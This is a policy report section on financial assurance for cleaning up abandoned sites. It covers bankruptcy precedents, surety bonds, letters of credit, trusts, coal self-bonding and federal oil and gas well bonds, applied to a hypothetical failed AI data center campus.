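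In *Ohio v. Kovacs* (1985), the US Supreme Court decided that bankruptcy can cancel some cleanup duties. William Kovacs ran a company with a hazardous waste site in Hamilton, Ohio. He agreed to a court order to clean it up but did not comply, so the state had a receiver take over the site and then sought part of his income to pay for the work. Kovacs filed for personal bankruptcy. The Court ruled unanimously that the order had become a debt bankruptcy could cancel, because the state was by then seeking only money. It added that anyone in possession of the site still had to obey environmental law.

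A year later the Court limited a trustee's power to abandon property that costs more to keep than it is worth. *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986) concerned Quanta Resources, a bankrupt waste oil processor that had stored more than 70,000 gallons of contaminated oil at its New York site. The oil contained PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals. The trustee could not sell the site, so he abandoned it, removing the guards and shutting down the fire suppression system. New York spent about $2.5 million to make the site safe.

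The Court held 5–4 that a trustee may not abandon property in violation of a law reasonably designed to protect public health or safety from identified hazards. In a footnote, the Court called this a narrow exception that did not cover speculative future violations, and many lower courts have since applied it only to imminent dangers.

At an empty data center, *Midlantic* would probably require the trustee to deal with leaking diesel tanks and damaged batteries, but would be much less likely to require anyone to demolish the buildings. The estimate for the illustrative campus puts surveying the site, draining fluids and removing electrical equipment at $22 million to $44 million, out of a total of $242 million to $614 million. *Midlantic* might ensure that most of this work is paid for, if the bankrupt company has the money.

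A company that survives bankruptcy has a harder time escaping its cleanup obligations. In *United States v. Apex Oil* (2009), a federal appeals court held that a reorganized company still had to clean up groundwater contamination, at an estimated cost of $150 million. The law behind the order did not let the government demand money instead, so there was no debt for the bankruptcy to cancel. But the ruling is little help against a special-purpose company, which may have no business left to reorganize.

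Canada's Supreme Court went further in 2019 in *Orphan Well Association v. Grant Thornton*, usually known as *Redwater*. Redwater Energy, a small Alberta oil and gas company, had gone bankrupt owing about C$5 million to its main lender. The trustee wanted to keep and sell 17 productive wells and disclaim most of the rest, which would have cost more to plug and clean up than they were worth. The Court ruled five to two that the trustee could not do this. It held that Alberta's regulator was enforcing a public duty, not collecting a debt as a creditor, so the bankrupt company's property had to go toward the cleanup before its lenders received anything.

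Suppose the illustrative campus closes and nobody wants the buildings, but the chips sell for $1 billion. Under the usual American order of priority, a lender with a claim on the chips takes the whole $1 billion. Under a rule like *Redwater*, the money would first go toward clearing the site, leaving the lender between $386 million and $758 million.

Even so, putting cleanup ahead of lenders only helps if the bankrupt company has assets to sell. If the chips are worthless too, the county gets nothing under either rule. If a separate company owns the chips, the $1 billion doesn't belong to the bankrupt company. If another operator buys the whole campus, most of the clearing is unnecessary. Priority over lenders helps most when a closed site has few uses but still contains valuable property, and developers can avoid that situation by splitting the ownership. Changing the ranking of creditors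 would therefore be a poor substitute for money secured in advance.

*Redwater* also depended on a cleanup duty that a regulator could enforce. A county that never required site clearance would have no comparable duty to put ahead of the lenders' claims.

### Computing companies that have failed

Core Scientific, one of the largest American bitcoin miners, filed for Chapter 11 in December 2022. The price of bitcoin had collapsed, power had become expensive, and Celsius, a bankrupt crypto lender and Core Scientific customer, was disputing its share of the electricity bill. Core Scientific owned its own data centers and also housed machines for others, so its bankruptcy is one of the closest precedents for the failure of an AI data center company.

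Core Scientific kept most of its sites open during its bankruptcy and went on buying power for them. It got out of its contract with Celsius and switched off about 37,000 of Celsius's machines in January 2023. Celsius later paid $14 million in cash and settled its claims against Core Scientific in exchange for an unfinished site in Texas. One equipment lender, NYDIG, took back about 27,000 mining machines and canceled a $38.6 million debt in return. Other creditors received new debt or shares. When Core Scientific left bankruptcy in January 2024, it had cut its debt by about $400 million, and its existing shareholders kept around 60% of the company.

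Months later, Core Scientific agreed to house AI chips for CoreWeave under 12-year contracts. AI companies badly needed sites that already had power, and Core Scientific had several.

That case gives some hope that failed data centers can find new uses, but the timing was lucky. A slump in bitcoin had ruined the company, and a boom in another kind of computing then created demand for its sites. A campus that fails in an AI slump could be reused at full scale only if some other industry wanted 1,000 MW at that location.

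Compute North, which also housed bitcoin miners, had filed for bankruptcy three months before Core Scientific. It sold its sites and wound itself up, but the computing continued under new owners. One of its lenders, Generate Capital, took over facilities in Nebraska and Texas.

The 2026 bankruptcies are less useful as a guide. Poolin, a bitcoin miner, filed for Chapter 11 in New Jersey with more than $173 million in liabilities and a plan to sell its assets, according to Law360's *Crypto Miner Poolin Hits Ch. 11 After China Ban, Market Slump*. Character.AI, a chatbot company, filed in October, citing high costs and possible liability from lawsuits, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Character.AI uses computing, so its failure is closer to a data center losing a customer than to a data center closing. Compute Law Blog found no publicly reported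 default on bonds backed by data centers as of May 2026, although it cautioned that many private deals are never reported.

### AI debt after the market falls of 2026

Lenders became much more selective in the autumn of 2026. Shares tied to AI fell sharply, and by late October some bonds and loans for AI infrastructure were yielding more than 10%, according to JRJ's *AI债务融资激增 华尔街信贷市场开始担忧吃不消* (2026). The cost of insuring the debts of Oracle, Broadcom and SpaceX had risen to levels more typical of junk-rated companies. Musk warned that hundreds of neoclouds could fail for lack of new financing.

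The interest rate CoreWeave faces depends heavily on whose name is behind the loan. In late November, banks were preparing a $4.5 billion loan to buy chips that CoreWeave would run for Meta in Dalton, Georgia. *CoreWeave Can Now Borrow at 7% With Meta's Name on the Loan* (Ehsan, 2026) reports early talk of interest at 7% to 7.5%. CoreWeave's own unsecured bond, due in 2031, was yielding 18%. The price of insuring its debt implied a more than 70% chance of default within five years. That figure is worrying, though it probably overstates the true odds because sellers of such insurance also charge for taking the risk.

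The largest tenants can still pay, which is a strong reason for optimism about campuses with long leases to profitable companies. Meta sold €9 billion of bonds in November and attracted a record €53 billion of orders, according to *Meta borrows €9bn in euros, at up to 6.4% until 2065* (Rijo, 2026). If a neocloud fails while Meta still wants the computing, the lenders can keep the chips running and collect what Meta pays. The site then stays open, and the neocloud's shareholders and unsecured lenders take most of the loss.

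Financing is weaker in the rest of the market, where some companies rely on short loans that they will soon have to replace. Nebius took a 364-day loan, according to Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026). Cape Fear Advisors' *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (2026) reports that Core Scientific has drawn $925 million from a temporary loan with a one-year limit on its parent guarantee. A company with paying tenants can still fail if it cannot refinance on time.

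A developer may also fail to finish the building, even with a strong tenant. CleanSpark, a bitcoin miner developing a data center for Meta, had to sell $2.3 billion of bonds at 98.5 cents on the dollar, even with an interest rate of 7.875%. The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets* treats the deal as one of the clearest signs that financing was becoming harder.

The greater danger is that many commitments come due at once. At the end of March 2026, Meta had $182.88 billion of leases that had not yet started, mostly for data centers and related facilities. It could cover the Hyperion guarantee with a few months' profit, but it would be most likely to leave Hyperion in a slump, when its other commitments would also be a burden. NVIDIA has a similar problem. It has put more than $170 billion at risk to support neoclouds, according to The Information's *Nvidia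 Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds*, and a collapse in demand for computing would hurt its own sales just as those companies needed help.

Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, also warned its clients in October that even the technology giants could be drawn in through the projects they support. It was not predicting a credit crunch, and the giants raised tens of billions of dollars that week. For now, the giants' credit limits the risk to lenders who hold their guarantees. It protects a county or utility much less, because either can collect from a tenant only if it obtained its own promise of payment, ideally before construction began.

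## How bonds, letters of credit, trusts and guarantees pay out

A county or utility that wants its own source of payment can ask the operator for cash or for a promise to pay from an insurer, bank or parent company. These can all have the same face value, but some are much more likely to pay out than others. Federal rules for hazardous waste sites are a good guide to how these arrangements work, because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) prescribes their terms in detail. A county could adapt most of those terms for a data center.

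### Surety bonds

A surety bond has three parties. The company that owes the cleanup buys the bond and pays a yearly premium, an insurer issues it, and the regulator can claim on it. The penal sum is the most the insurer will pay, and at a hazardous waste site it must at least equal the latest estimate of closure costs. According to EPA's *RCRA Subtitle C Financial Assurance Instrument Fact Sheet* (2015), a claim works like this:

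1. The regulator writes to the insurer, explaining which duty the company has failed to perform.
2. Under a payment bond, the insurer pays the penal sum into a standby trust, an account that the company had to set up when it bought the bond. Under a performance bond, the insurer can choose to do the work itself.
3. The regulator uses the trust to pay contractors.
4. The insurer can try to recover its money from the company.

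A surety bond differs from ordinary insurance because the insurer expects its customer to repay any claim it pays, so it judges that customer much as a lender would. A car insurer, by contrast, expects claims and spreads their cost across its customers.

If the company goes bankrupt, the insurer that issued the bond still owes the money, because the freeze on debt collection generally protects only the bankrupt company. But the insurer may dispute whether the company broke the bond's terms, which can delay payment.

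The insurer can also cancel the bond with 120 days' notice. The company then has 90 days to replace it. If the company doesn't, the regulator can demand payment during the remaining 30 days, even if the site is still operating. For example, if notice arrives on March 1, the company has until May 30 to replace the bond, and the regulator has until June 29 to demand payment, after which it may have no bond to claim against.

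Insurers can fail too. *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, describes an insurer that became insolvent after issuing $760,000 of bonds for four Alabama mines. By May 2017, the state had collected only $127,000.

### Letters of credit and cash

A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay when the regulator presents the agreed documents, usually the original letter and a sight draft (a written demand for immediate payment). The bank checks only the documents, not whether the company defaulted, and American commercial law generally gives it up to seven business days to pay. A letter of credit is therefore faster than a bond and harder to dispute. The bank then has to recover the money from its customer.

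EPA puts the bank's annual fee for a letter of credit at 0.5% to 1% of the letter's value, and the bank often requires collateral. The regulator's main risks involve paperwork. It needs the original document, which EPA suggests keeping in a fireproof safe. The letter renews automatically every year unless the bank gives 120 days' notice, and it may lapse if the regulator doesn't act on that notice. The bank may also end the letter of credit if the regulator draws only part of the money, so EPA advises regulators to consider drawing the full amount at once.

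When a neutral party holds cash in escrow, payment doesn't depend on an insurer's or bank's willingness to pay. Taft notes that escrow ties up a lot of money at the start and could send a developer to a county that requires no financial security. The escrow agreement has to put the cash beyond the company's control, or other creditors may claim it if the company goes bankrupt.

### Trust funds and insurance

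With a trust fund, the company pays money to a trustee, who holds it for the regulator's benefit and invests it within set limits. If the company closes the site itself, it submits itemized bills and the trustee reimburses it once the regulator approves them. EPA lets the regulator withhold reimbursement if the total cost looks likely to be much more than the fund holds.

Companies fill many trusts gradually, as the owners of nuclear plants do over decades, so the money can fall short if a site closes early. If the illustrative campus had to build up $200 million in equal payments over 20 years, its trust would hold only $50 million plus investment income when it closed at the end of year 5. EPA originally proposed to accept only trusts for hazardous waste sites, with the closure fund fully paid at the start. After public comments, it proposed in 1980 to allow other instruments too.

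A company can also combine these instruments. In this example, a $150 million bond could cover the part of the trust still unpaid at the end of year 5, and the bond could shrink as the trust grew.

An insurance policy can also cover closure. According to EPA's *Financial Assurance Requirements for Hazardous Waste Treatment, Storage and Disposal Facilities*, the insurer cannot cancel or refuse to renew the policy unless the owner stops paying premiums. Since a failing company may stop paying, the policy needs a term that keeps it in force if the owner goes bankrupt.

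### Parent guarantees and pooled funds

A parent guarantee costs almost nothing because nobody sets money aside. If the operator fails to clear a hazardous waste site, the guarantor has to do the work or pay for it through a trust. EPA also accepts guarantees from sister companies and from firms with a "substantial business relationship" with the operator. Under a similar rule for data centers, a chip supplier might be able to guarantee a neocloud's cleanup.

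The guarantor must pass a financial test. One version requires a credit rating of BBB or better and tangible net worth of at least six times the estimated costs. At the illustrative campus's high estimate of $614 million, the guarantor would need about $3.7 billion in net worth, which a hyperscaler could easily meet. But companies submit new figures only once a year, up to 90 days after their financial year ends, so a regulator may rely on accounts that are 15 months old. The guarantor can also cancel with 120 days' notice, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (*40 CFR Part 264*).

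Pooled funds spread cleanup costs across an industry. In several coal states, a mining company posts a bond that may not cover its full cleanup cost and pays a fee on each ton of coal. The state uses the pool to help restore mines that members abandon. GAO's *Surface Coal Mining* found that West Virginia relied entirely on such a system. A pool gives small companies affordable cover, but unless the fees reflect risk, careful members help pay for cleanups that careless members leave behind.

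### What a bond costs

The yearly cost of a surety bond is

*premium rate × penal sum + collateral × its opportunity cost.*

The opportunity cost is the return the company gives up by posting collateral. Suppose a $200 million bond has an annual premium of 1.5%, and the insurer holds half the bond's amount as collateral that could have earned 5% a year elsewhere. The company would pay $3 million in premium and give up $5 million in returns, for a total cost of $8 million a year.

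A 2018 consultant's study of bonds for removing offshore platforms and wells provides a check on these assumptions. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), which manages offshore oil leases, uses the study in its *Initial Regulatory Impact Analysis*. The last column applies the study's rates to a $200 million bond.

| Company's credit | Premium | Collateral, as share of bond | Yearly cost |
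|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest investment grade | 0.5% to 1% | None | $1 million to $2 million |
| Other investment grade | 1% to 2% | 10% | $2.4 million to $4.4 million |
| Speculative | 2% to 3% | 25% to 35% | $4.9 million to $7.2 million |
| Highly speculative | 5% to 7% | 50% to 75% | $11.8 million to $16.6 million |

A 1.5% premium is therefore realistic for a fairly strong company, but that company would normally post much less collateral. BOEM also assumes that companies provide collateral through letters of credit, at 1.75% a year, instead of setting aside cash. On that basis, the example would cost $4.75 million.

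Still, $8 million is a reasonable figure for a new special-purpose company, which may have no credit rating, because BOEM's average for unrated companies works out to $8.2 million. Phillips-Robins and colleagues' revenue estimate implies that a new 1,000 MW campus would earn that in about three hours. Covering the high estimate of $614 million would cost only about $25 million a year at the same rate.

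The next table compares the instruments for $200 million of cover. The payout speeds are rough estimates, and litigation could slow any of them.

| Instrument | Yearly cost | Speed | If the operator goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surety bond | $1 million to $17 million | Weeks to months | Insurer still owes |
| Letter of credit | $1 million to $3.5 million, plus any collateral | Days | Bank still owes |
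| Cash escrow | $10 million at 5%, less interest earned | Days | Safe if the company cannot reclaim the cash |
| Full trust fund | $10 million at 5%, less investment income | Weeks | Safe |
| Insurance | Depends on the policy | Weeks to months | Insurer owes if the policy is in force |
| Parent guarantee | Almost nothing | Months or years if disputed | Depends on the parent's finances |
| Pooled fund | Fees set by the state | Depends on the state | Safe unless too many members fail |

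### How insurers screen companies

The checks an insurer makes before issuing a bond may be as useful to a county as the bond itself. The insurer examines the company's accounts and, if the company looks weak, charges more, asks for more collateral or refuses to issue the bond. In S&P's historical figures, which BOEM reproduces, 0.9% of investment grade companies defaulted within five years, against 14.6% of those with speculative ratings. A county has no staff to assess this risk and loses little by leaving the assessment to an insurer with its own money at stake. The screening works only if the operator must get the bond before it builds. It will also keep out some new companies with sound projects, which was one of Shavell's concerns about minimum asset rules.

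A bond can add to a company's financial troubles, because the insurer may demand more collateral when the company's credit weakens. If a $200 million bond required 10% collateral when the company was strong and 75% after its credit collapsed, the company would have to find another $130 million. It might be unable to do so, and the insurer would then have good reason to cancel the bond.

Insurers are also wary of guaranteeing obligations that last for decades or have vague conditions. They can judge whether a company will probably survive the next few years, but not the next 30. GAO reports a similar problem with coal mines that pollute water indefinitely. Surety bonds suit shorter jobs with a clear end, so some states instead use trust funds to pay for water treatment.

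"Ceases operations" would be too vague a trigger for payment on a data center bond. An operator might keep 5% of the servers running for years to avoid a claim, or a government might order the computers off for six months when the owner intends to restart them. A clearer trigger might be that the site has used less than 5% of its contracted power for 12 months and the owner has no approved plan to reuse the site. The bond should also specify whether time under a shutdown order counts toward the 12 months.

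### Coal companies that guaranteed themselves

The US federal mining law of 1977 allows states to accept self-bonds from coal companies, in which a company guarantees its own cleanup without collateral or a third party. To qualify, a company needs a history of solvency and either an A credit rating, $10 million of net worth or $20 million of fixed assets in the United States. Its self-bonds cannot exceed a quarter of its tangible net worth in the country.

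Alpha Natural Resources went bankrupt in August 2015, Arch Coal in January 2016 and Peabody Energy in April 2016. Estimates of their self-bonds vary, perhaps because they use different dates and ways of counting. Insurance Journal's *U.S. to Hear Concerns Over Coal Mines' Self-Bonding* (2016) gives roughly $3.6 billion, based on securities filings, while GAO cites a federal figure of about $2 billion. Earth Track's *Self-Bonding in an Era of Coal Bankruptcy* puts self-bonds at $3.86 billion nationwide, including $2.4 billion held by bankrupt coal companies.

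GAO describes how little power a regulator had once a company was in trouble. In 2015 Wyoming found that one coal company had stopped meeting the conditions for its $411 million self-bond, and ordered the company to provide another kind of assurance. The operator went bankrupt without doing so. Wyoming could have stopped the mining, but that would have cut off the income most likely to pay for cleanup. Instead, the state let the mine continue without valid assurance. It accepted a high-priority claim of $61 million in case the company was liquidated, about 15 cents per dollar of the self-bond. The operator replaced the self-bond about 17 months after the order.

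All three companies completed their reorganization plans. According to the Interior Department, by October 2017 they had replaced their self-bonds with other kinds of assurance or were expected to. The states therefore seem to have avoided the worst outcome, but only because the companies survived. If the companies had closed for good, the states' self-bonds would have left them with claims against bankrupt companies.

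The eligibility rules for self-bonding relied on past financial figures, and a subsidiary could qualify even if its parent was in financial trouble. A state might also not know how much the company had self-bonded elsewhere. Federal officials advised states in August 2016 not to accept new self-bonds but later withdrew the advice. As of February 2026, Congress had not acted on GAO's recommendation to end self-bonding.

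The Bureau of Land Management abolished self-bonds for metal mines in 2001, partly because any company strong enough to qualify should have little trouble getting another kind of assurance. That argument applies to hyperscalers too. A guarantee from Meta or Google is far stronger than a coal company's self-bond, but either company could probably buy a $200 million bond for $1 million or $2 million a year, so exempting them saves very little money.

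If a county accepts a guarantee, it should require a replacement as soon as the guarantor loses its investment grade rating. BOEM studied 276 North American oil and gas companies that went bankrupt between January 2015 and June 2021. None had held an investment grade rating in the previous ten years, so this rule would have given regulators plenty of warning. But 77% had no rating a year before bankruptcy, so unrated companies should have to provide secure assurance from the start.

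### When a whole industry fails

Correlated failure means that many companies default for the same reason at about the same time. An instrument that easily covers one default may then run out of money.

Suppose 20 campuses share a fund of $800 million. Each would cost $400 million to clear and has a 2% chance of failing in any year. If the failures are independent, the fund falls short only when three or more campuses fail in one year, which has a probability of about 0.7%. Now suppose that all 20 fail together once every 50 years and none fails at any other time. Each campus still has a 2% yearly risk, and the average cost is still $160 million a year. But when they fail, clearing them costs $8 billion, and the fund is $7.2 billion short. An insurer that set premiums from the average loss alone would charge the same in both cases.

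IEEFA, an energy research group, drew a similar lesson from the coal bankruptcies and called for closer scrutiny of both mining companies and the insurers that back their cleanup. The risk could be greater for data centers, because the same slump could lower the value of any chips an insurer held as collateral and weaken any parent company or supplier that had guaranteed several sites.

Large insurers have some protection because they also insure construction and other industries, but they may still limit how much they cover in any one industry. In 2016, when BOEM demanded more offshore bonds, critics argued that the bonding industry could not supply them. The insurers' trade association disputed this, according to Oil & Gas 360's *Surety Industry Weighs In on New OCS Supplemental Bonding Requirements*. When BOEM sought another $6.9 billion of assurance in 2024, the law firm Troutman Pepper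 (2024) noted that offshore companies were finding bonds increasingly hard to get.

Cash, or a fully funded trust invested in government bonds, is the safest choice in a slump because it doesn't depend on anyone connected to AI. A county that can't get either could at least require its letters of credit and surety bonds to come from several institutions, and check how much AI debt each holds.

### The choices a rule has to make

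Hazardous waste rules base the required amount of financial assurance on what an outside contractor would charge, and the Code of Federal Regulations forbids deducting salvage value. The regulator also has to decide how much risk of a shortfall to accept. Offshore rules adopted in 2024 use an estimate with a 70% chance of covering the full cost. In March 2026 the government proposed lowering that to 50%. Together with other proposed changes, this would cut required assurance by about $6.2 billion and save companies about $487 million a year, according to BOEM's *Risk Management and Financial Assurance for OCS Lease and Grant Obligations* (2026).

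A flat sum, such as a blanket bond covering many oil wells, is easier to administer but may be far from the actual cost. Individual estimates can also be wrong. American coal companies forfeited more than 450 financial assurances between July 2007 and June 2016. GAO reports that the money was enough in about 52% of cases and too little in 22%. In the rest, regulators had not yet determined whether it was enough.

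The operator can provide the full cleanup sum before construction, provide it in stages as each building goes up, or pay it in over many years. Staged funding would rise with the cleanup cost, so the county wouldn't have to cover a shortfall if the site closed early.

EPA requires hazardous waste sites to adjust their closure cost estimates for inflation every year. A data center should also update its estimate when it adds generators or new kinds of batteries. If the update comes late, the company may be unable to pay the increase. Utah reviewed a coal mine's $445,000 assurance in 2014 and asked for another $195,000, but the company had filed for bankruptcy the year before and never paid.

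**Transfers.** When a hazardous waste site changes hands, the seller's assurance must stay in place until the buyer provides its own, which it must do within six months. The 2026 offshore proposal would instead excuse the current owner from extra assurance if a past owner that is still liable has a good enough credit rating. The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main trade group, opposes this, arguing that it shifts the burden to stronger companies that have already sold (API, 2026). Past owners are a useful second source of money, but they owe only the obligations that built up before they sold, so a county would be safer with the buyer's bond as well.

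**Release.** The regulator should return money in stages as inspectors confirm that the work is complete, perhaps starting with the fuel and batteries. At each stage, it should keep enough to finish the job if the company stops. An owner with a bond like the one in the example keeps paying up to $8 million a year until the final release, which gives it a reason to finish promptly.

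## What oil and gas well bonds have achieved

Federal officials faced the same choices when they set minimum bonds for oil and gas wells in the 1950s and 1960s. They chose low, flat sums and left them unchanged for about 60 years. By then, the bonds covered only a few percent of the likely cleanup cost. Even so, a study of Texas suggests that requiring bonds can change which companies drill and how carefully they work.

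### How a well becomes an orphan

When a well stops producing, its owner is supposed to plug it, sealing the hole so that oil, gas and salty water cannot escape, and then remove the equipment and restore the land. A well is called an orphan if its owner has not done this, nobody else is liable for the work, and the bond is too small to pay for it.

Wells usually become orphaned slowly. As a well ages and its output falls, a large company may sell it to a smaller one with lower overheads. The sale can make economic sense, since the smaller company may profit from oil the larger one would have left in the ground. But the duty to plug the well passes to a company with fewer assets.

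When the well stops making money, the new owner often leaves it idle so that it can restart the well if prices rise and delay paying for cleanup. If cleanup costs $76,000 and the owner can earn 6% on its money, each year of delay is worth about $4,600 per well. Then prices fall, the company goes bankrupt and nobody wants its idle wells, as happened with Redwater in Alberta. The state becomes responsible for them, or the federal government if they are on federal land.

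The Bureau of Land Management (BLM), which leases federal land for drilling, can pursue past owners, but only for obligations that arose before they sold. GAO's *Bureau of Land Management Should Address Risks from Insufficient Bonds* (2019) identified 2,294 unreclaimed wells on federal land that had produced nothing since at least June 2008, when oil and gas prices were near record highs. GAO thought the owners were unlikely to reopen these wells because forecasters expected prices to stay well below those highs until 2050.

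Bankruptcies tend to cluster. The Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* reports that 31 companies filed for bankruptcy in Texas in one year of the pandemic, and that a wave of abandoned wells followed.

### What a blanket bond covers

Raimi, Krupnick and colleagues (2021), in *Decommissioning Orphaned and Abandoned Oil and Gas Wells*, analyzed the costs of decommissioning up to 19,500 wells. The median cost was about $20,000 for plugging alone and $76,000 for plugging and restoring the surface. Deeper wells cost more, and a few cost over $1 million. According to Resources for the Future's *New Study Reveals Key Factors for Estimating Costs*, the researchers chose wells in Kansas, Montana, New Mexico, Pennsylvania and Texas because these states differ in geology, history and regulation.

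Later estimates are a little lower. *Costs and Benefits of Decommissioning Orphaned Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) finds an average of about $67,000 across roughly 2,150 sites in six states. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Modernized Oil and Gas Bonding Protects American Taxpayers* (2026) cites a BLM average of $71,000 and a range of $35,000 to $200,000. A few very expensive wells can raise an average, so the typical well in these groups may have cost even less. The studies also differ in their mix of wells and the amount of restoration. Raimi's $76,000 is a reasonable figure for a full cleanup, though perhaps slightly high.

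A blanket bond covers all of a company's wells in a state, or in the whole country, with one sum. The share of the cleanup that it can pay for is

*bond ÷ (number of wells × cost per well).*

A $500,000 statewide bond for a company with 500 wells provides $1,000 per well. Cleaning up all 500 at $76,000 each would cost $38 million, so the bond covers 1.3% of the cost. The table compares the federal statewide minimum before 2024, which was $25,000, with the $500,000 minimum that BLM adopted that year. The middle row uses 49 wells, the average number covered by a statewide bond in 2018.

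| Wells under one bond | Cleanup cost | Covered by $25,000 | Covered by $500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $380,000 | 7% | All of it |
| 49 | $3.7 million | 0.7% | 13% |
| 500 | $38 million | 0.07% | 1.3% |

A company with a blanket bond at the minimum can add another well without increasing the bond. It also gains little by plugging one, because BLM holds a statewide bond until the company has finished with every well under it. If the owner of 500 wells spends $760,000 to plug ten of them, its bond stays the same. If each well had its own $76,000 bond, the same work would release $760,000 in bonds. GAO recommended considering the number of wells because a bond that shrinks as a company plugs its wells rewards it for doing so promptly.

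Some states adjust bond amounts for the number or depth of wells, but not always by enough. When GAO reported in 2019, Texas let companies choose between $2 per foot of total well depth and a flat sum of $25,000 for up to 10 wells, $50,000 for 11 to 99, and $250,000 for 100 or more. A company with 500 wells, each 6,000 feet deep, could therefore post $250,000 instead of $6 million. Even the $2 rate was only a fifth of the plugging cost per foot that one BLM field office assumed.

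### GAO's findings from 2019 to 2026

In 2018, BLM held an average of $2,122 in bonds for each well on federal land, slightly less than in 2008 after adjusting for inflation. GAO compared the bonds with cleanup costs of $20,000 for a low-cost well and $145,000 for a high-cost one, based on estimates BLM had filed in bankruptcy cases.

About 84% of the bonds, covering 99.5% of the wells in GAO's sample, were too small even if every well was cheap to clean up. Fewer than 1% of the bonds would have been enough if every well was expensive to clean up. GAO could link only about 80% of wells to a bond, but the shortfall is so large that the missing records probably wouldn't change the conclusion.

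The main cause was the legal minimum, at which 82% of bonds were set. The minimum was $10,000 for a bond covering one lease, $25,000 for one covering a state and $150,000 for one covering the whole country. If these amounts had kept up with inflation, they would have reached about $66,000, $198,000 and $1.19 million by 2018. One bond covered 6,654 wells, which works out to about $23 a well if it was set at the nationwide minimum.

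BLM could demand larger bonds from individual companies, and its policy was to review every bond at least every five years. But in fiscal years 2016 and 2017 it failed to obtain about 84% of the increases its offices proposed. Officials told GAO that it was hard to get more money from companies already in financial trouble. Coal regulators had the same problem with self-bonds.

GAO also proposed that the industry pay to clean up wells that bonds did not cover. BLM offices had identified about $46 million in potential cleanup costs for orphan wells and inactive wells at risk of becoming orphaned. A fee of about $1,300 on each drilling application, or less than $350 a year on each inactive well, would raise that sum in a little over a decade. BLM replied that it had no authority to charge such a fee, and GAO reports that Congress had not granted that authority by February 2026. Wyoming taxes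 oil and gas sales to pay for cleanup, and reclaimed about 2,215 wells between 2014 and GAO's 2019 report.

Later audits found similar gaps elsewhere. In a 2024 report on land held in trust for tribes, GAO found that standard leases set no minimum for an individual bond and that nobody knew how many abandoned wells were on the land. GAO also reported that the government held about $3.5 billion in supplemental bonds for offshore cleanup in June 2023, against estimated costs of $40 billion to $70 billion. The likely loss is much smaller than that gap, because many offshore companies can pay for their own cleanup.

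The most recent audit is GAO's *Actions Needed to Improve Data Sharing at Interior* (January 2026). To review a bond, BLM staff still had to copy data by hand from two computer systems into a spreadsheet that calculates whether the company needs a larger bond. Staff described the process as slow and prone to error.

### The 2024 federal rule and the plan to reverse it

In April 2024, the Bureau of Land Management (BLM) raised the minimums to $150,000 for lease bonds and $500,000 for statewide bonds, and abolished nationwide bonds. It gave existing operators time to comply. It has since postponed the deadline for statewide bonds by a year to June 22, 2027, which is also the deadline for lease bonds, according to its *BLM extends regulatory deadlines for oil and gas leases*.

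In June 2026, the Bureau of Land Management's *Oil and Gas Leasing* (2026) proposed returning to bond minimums of $10,000 and $25,000, and asked whether to bring back nationwide bonds, with a minimum of $150,000. Under the old rules, nationwide bonds had provided the least money per well. The bureau reported in 2024 that the average nationwide bond covered 295 wells at $671 each, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense.

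The comment period closed on August 24. The Center for Western Priorities, a conservation group, found that 99.5% of 15,822 comments opposed the change (Groetzinger, 2026, *Commenters overwhelmingly oppose BLM's rollback of oil and gas rule, analysis finds*). Such counts may reflect how well campaigners organize more than they reflect public opinion.

BLM does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December 2026, so the higher minimums still seem to be law. However, many existing operators may never have to meet them.

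BLM argues that high minimums tie up money that companies could spend on drilling, and that it can still demand more from risky operators when it reviews their bonds. It has tightened those reviews since GAO's 2019 audit. Its current policy sets strict timelines and requires a bond for the full cleanup cost when more than half of a company's wells are idle. But a company with that many idle wells may already be unable to afford the bond. BLM would also be relying on manual reviews, and it previously failed to obtain most of the bond increases its reviewers called for.

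BLM estimates that lower bonds would save operators $7.4 million to $15.2 million a year. They would cost BLM and the public $1.3 million to $3 million a year, plus environmental damage that BLM did not price. WORC's *BLM Oil and Gas Rule Revision* quotes these figures from BLM's economic analysis in order to criticize BLM's plan to lower bonds.

At an average of $71,000 a well, $3 million would clean up about 42 wells. BLM identified 89 new orphan wells in the 21 months to April 2019, or about 50 a year, so the estimate is plausible for an ordinary year. The danger is a slump in which many companies fail together. Cleaning up all 2,294 long-idle wells that GAO identified would cost about $163 million at the same average.

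### The federal cleanup program of 2021

Taxpayers are already paying to clean up many of the wells that bonds did not cover. Congress provided $4.7 billion for orphan wells in the 2021 infrastructure law. That includes $1.93 billion in formula grants to states and $780 million in matching grants, according to the Department of the Interior's *Interior Unlocks Funds for Orphaned Well Clean Up*.

At $67,000 a site, $4.7 billion would clean up about 70,000 sites if all of it were spent on cleanup. Raimi and colleagues estimate that the country has millions of abandoned wells, although many are not orphans and may not need urgent attention.

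The Texas oil and gas regulator plugged 45% fewer wells with federal money in the first year of its formula grant than in the first year of an earlier grant, according to Oil & Gas 360. The regulator blamed federal reviews for endangered species and historic sites. In July 2025 the Interior Department revised its guidelines for both grant programs to help states move faster.

The 2026 study of six states also raises doubts about what the program has achieved for its cost. The roughly 2,150 sites cost about $145 million, or 3% of the $4.7 billion. The study estimated effects on jobs, methane emissions and property values, and found relatively small benefits overall. But Resources for the Future's *Federal Orphaned Oil and Gas Well Program Provided Benefits* reports that plugging was easily worthwhile for wells that leaked a lot of methane.

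Raimi, who worked on the study, calls the benefit estimates rough, and they may miss some harms, such as polluted groundwater. Still, the results suggest that fully restoring every well may not be worth the cost. They also support preventing orphaned wells by making companies account for cleanup costs before they drill.

### What a bond requirement did in Texas

The best evidence that bonds can change what companies do comes from *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019), a study of how a 2001 Texas law affected the state's oil and gas producers. The law required producers to buy bonds from private insurers to cover environmental costs they might otherwise escape through bankruptcy. Insurers priced the bonds according to a company's ability to cover those costs and its safety record, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the study.

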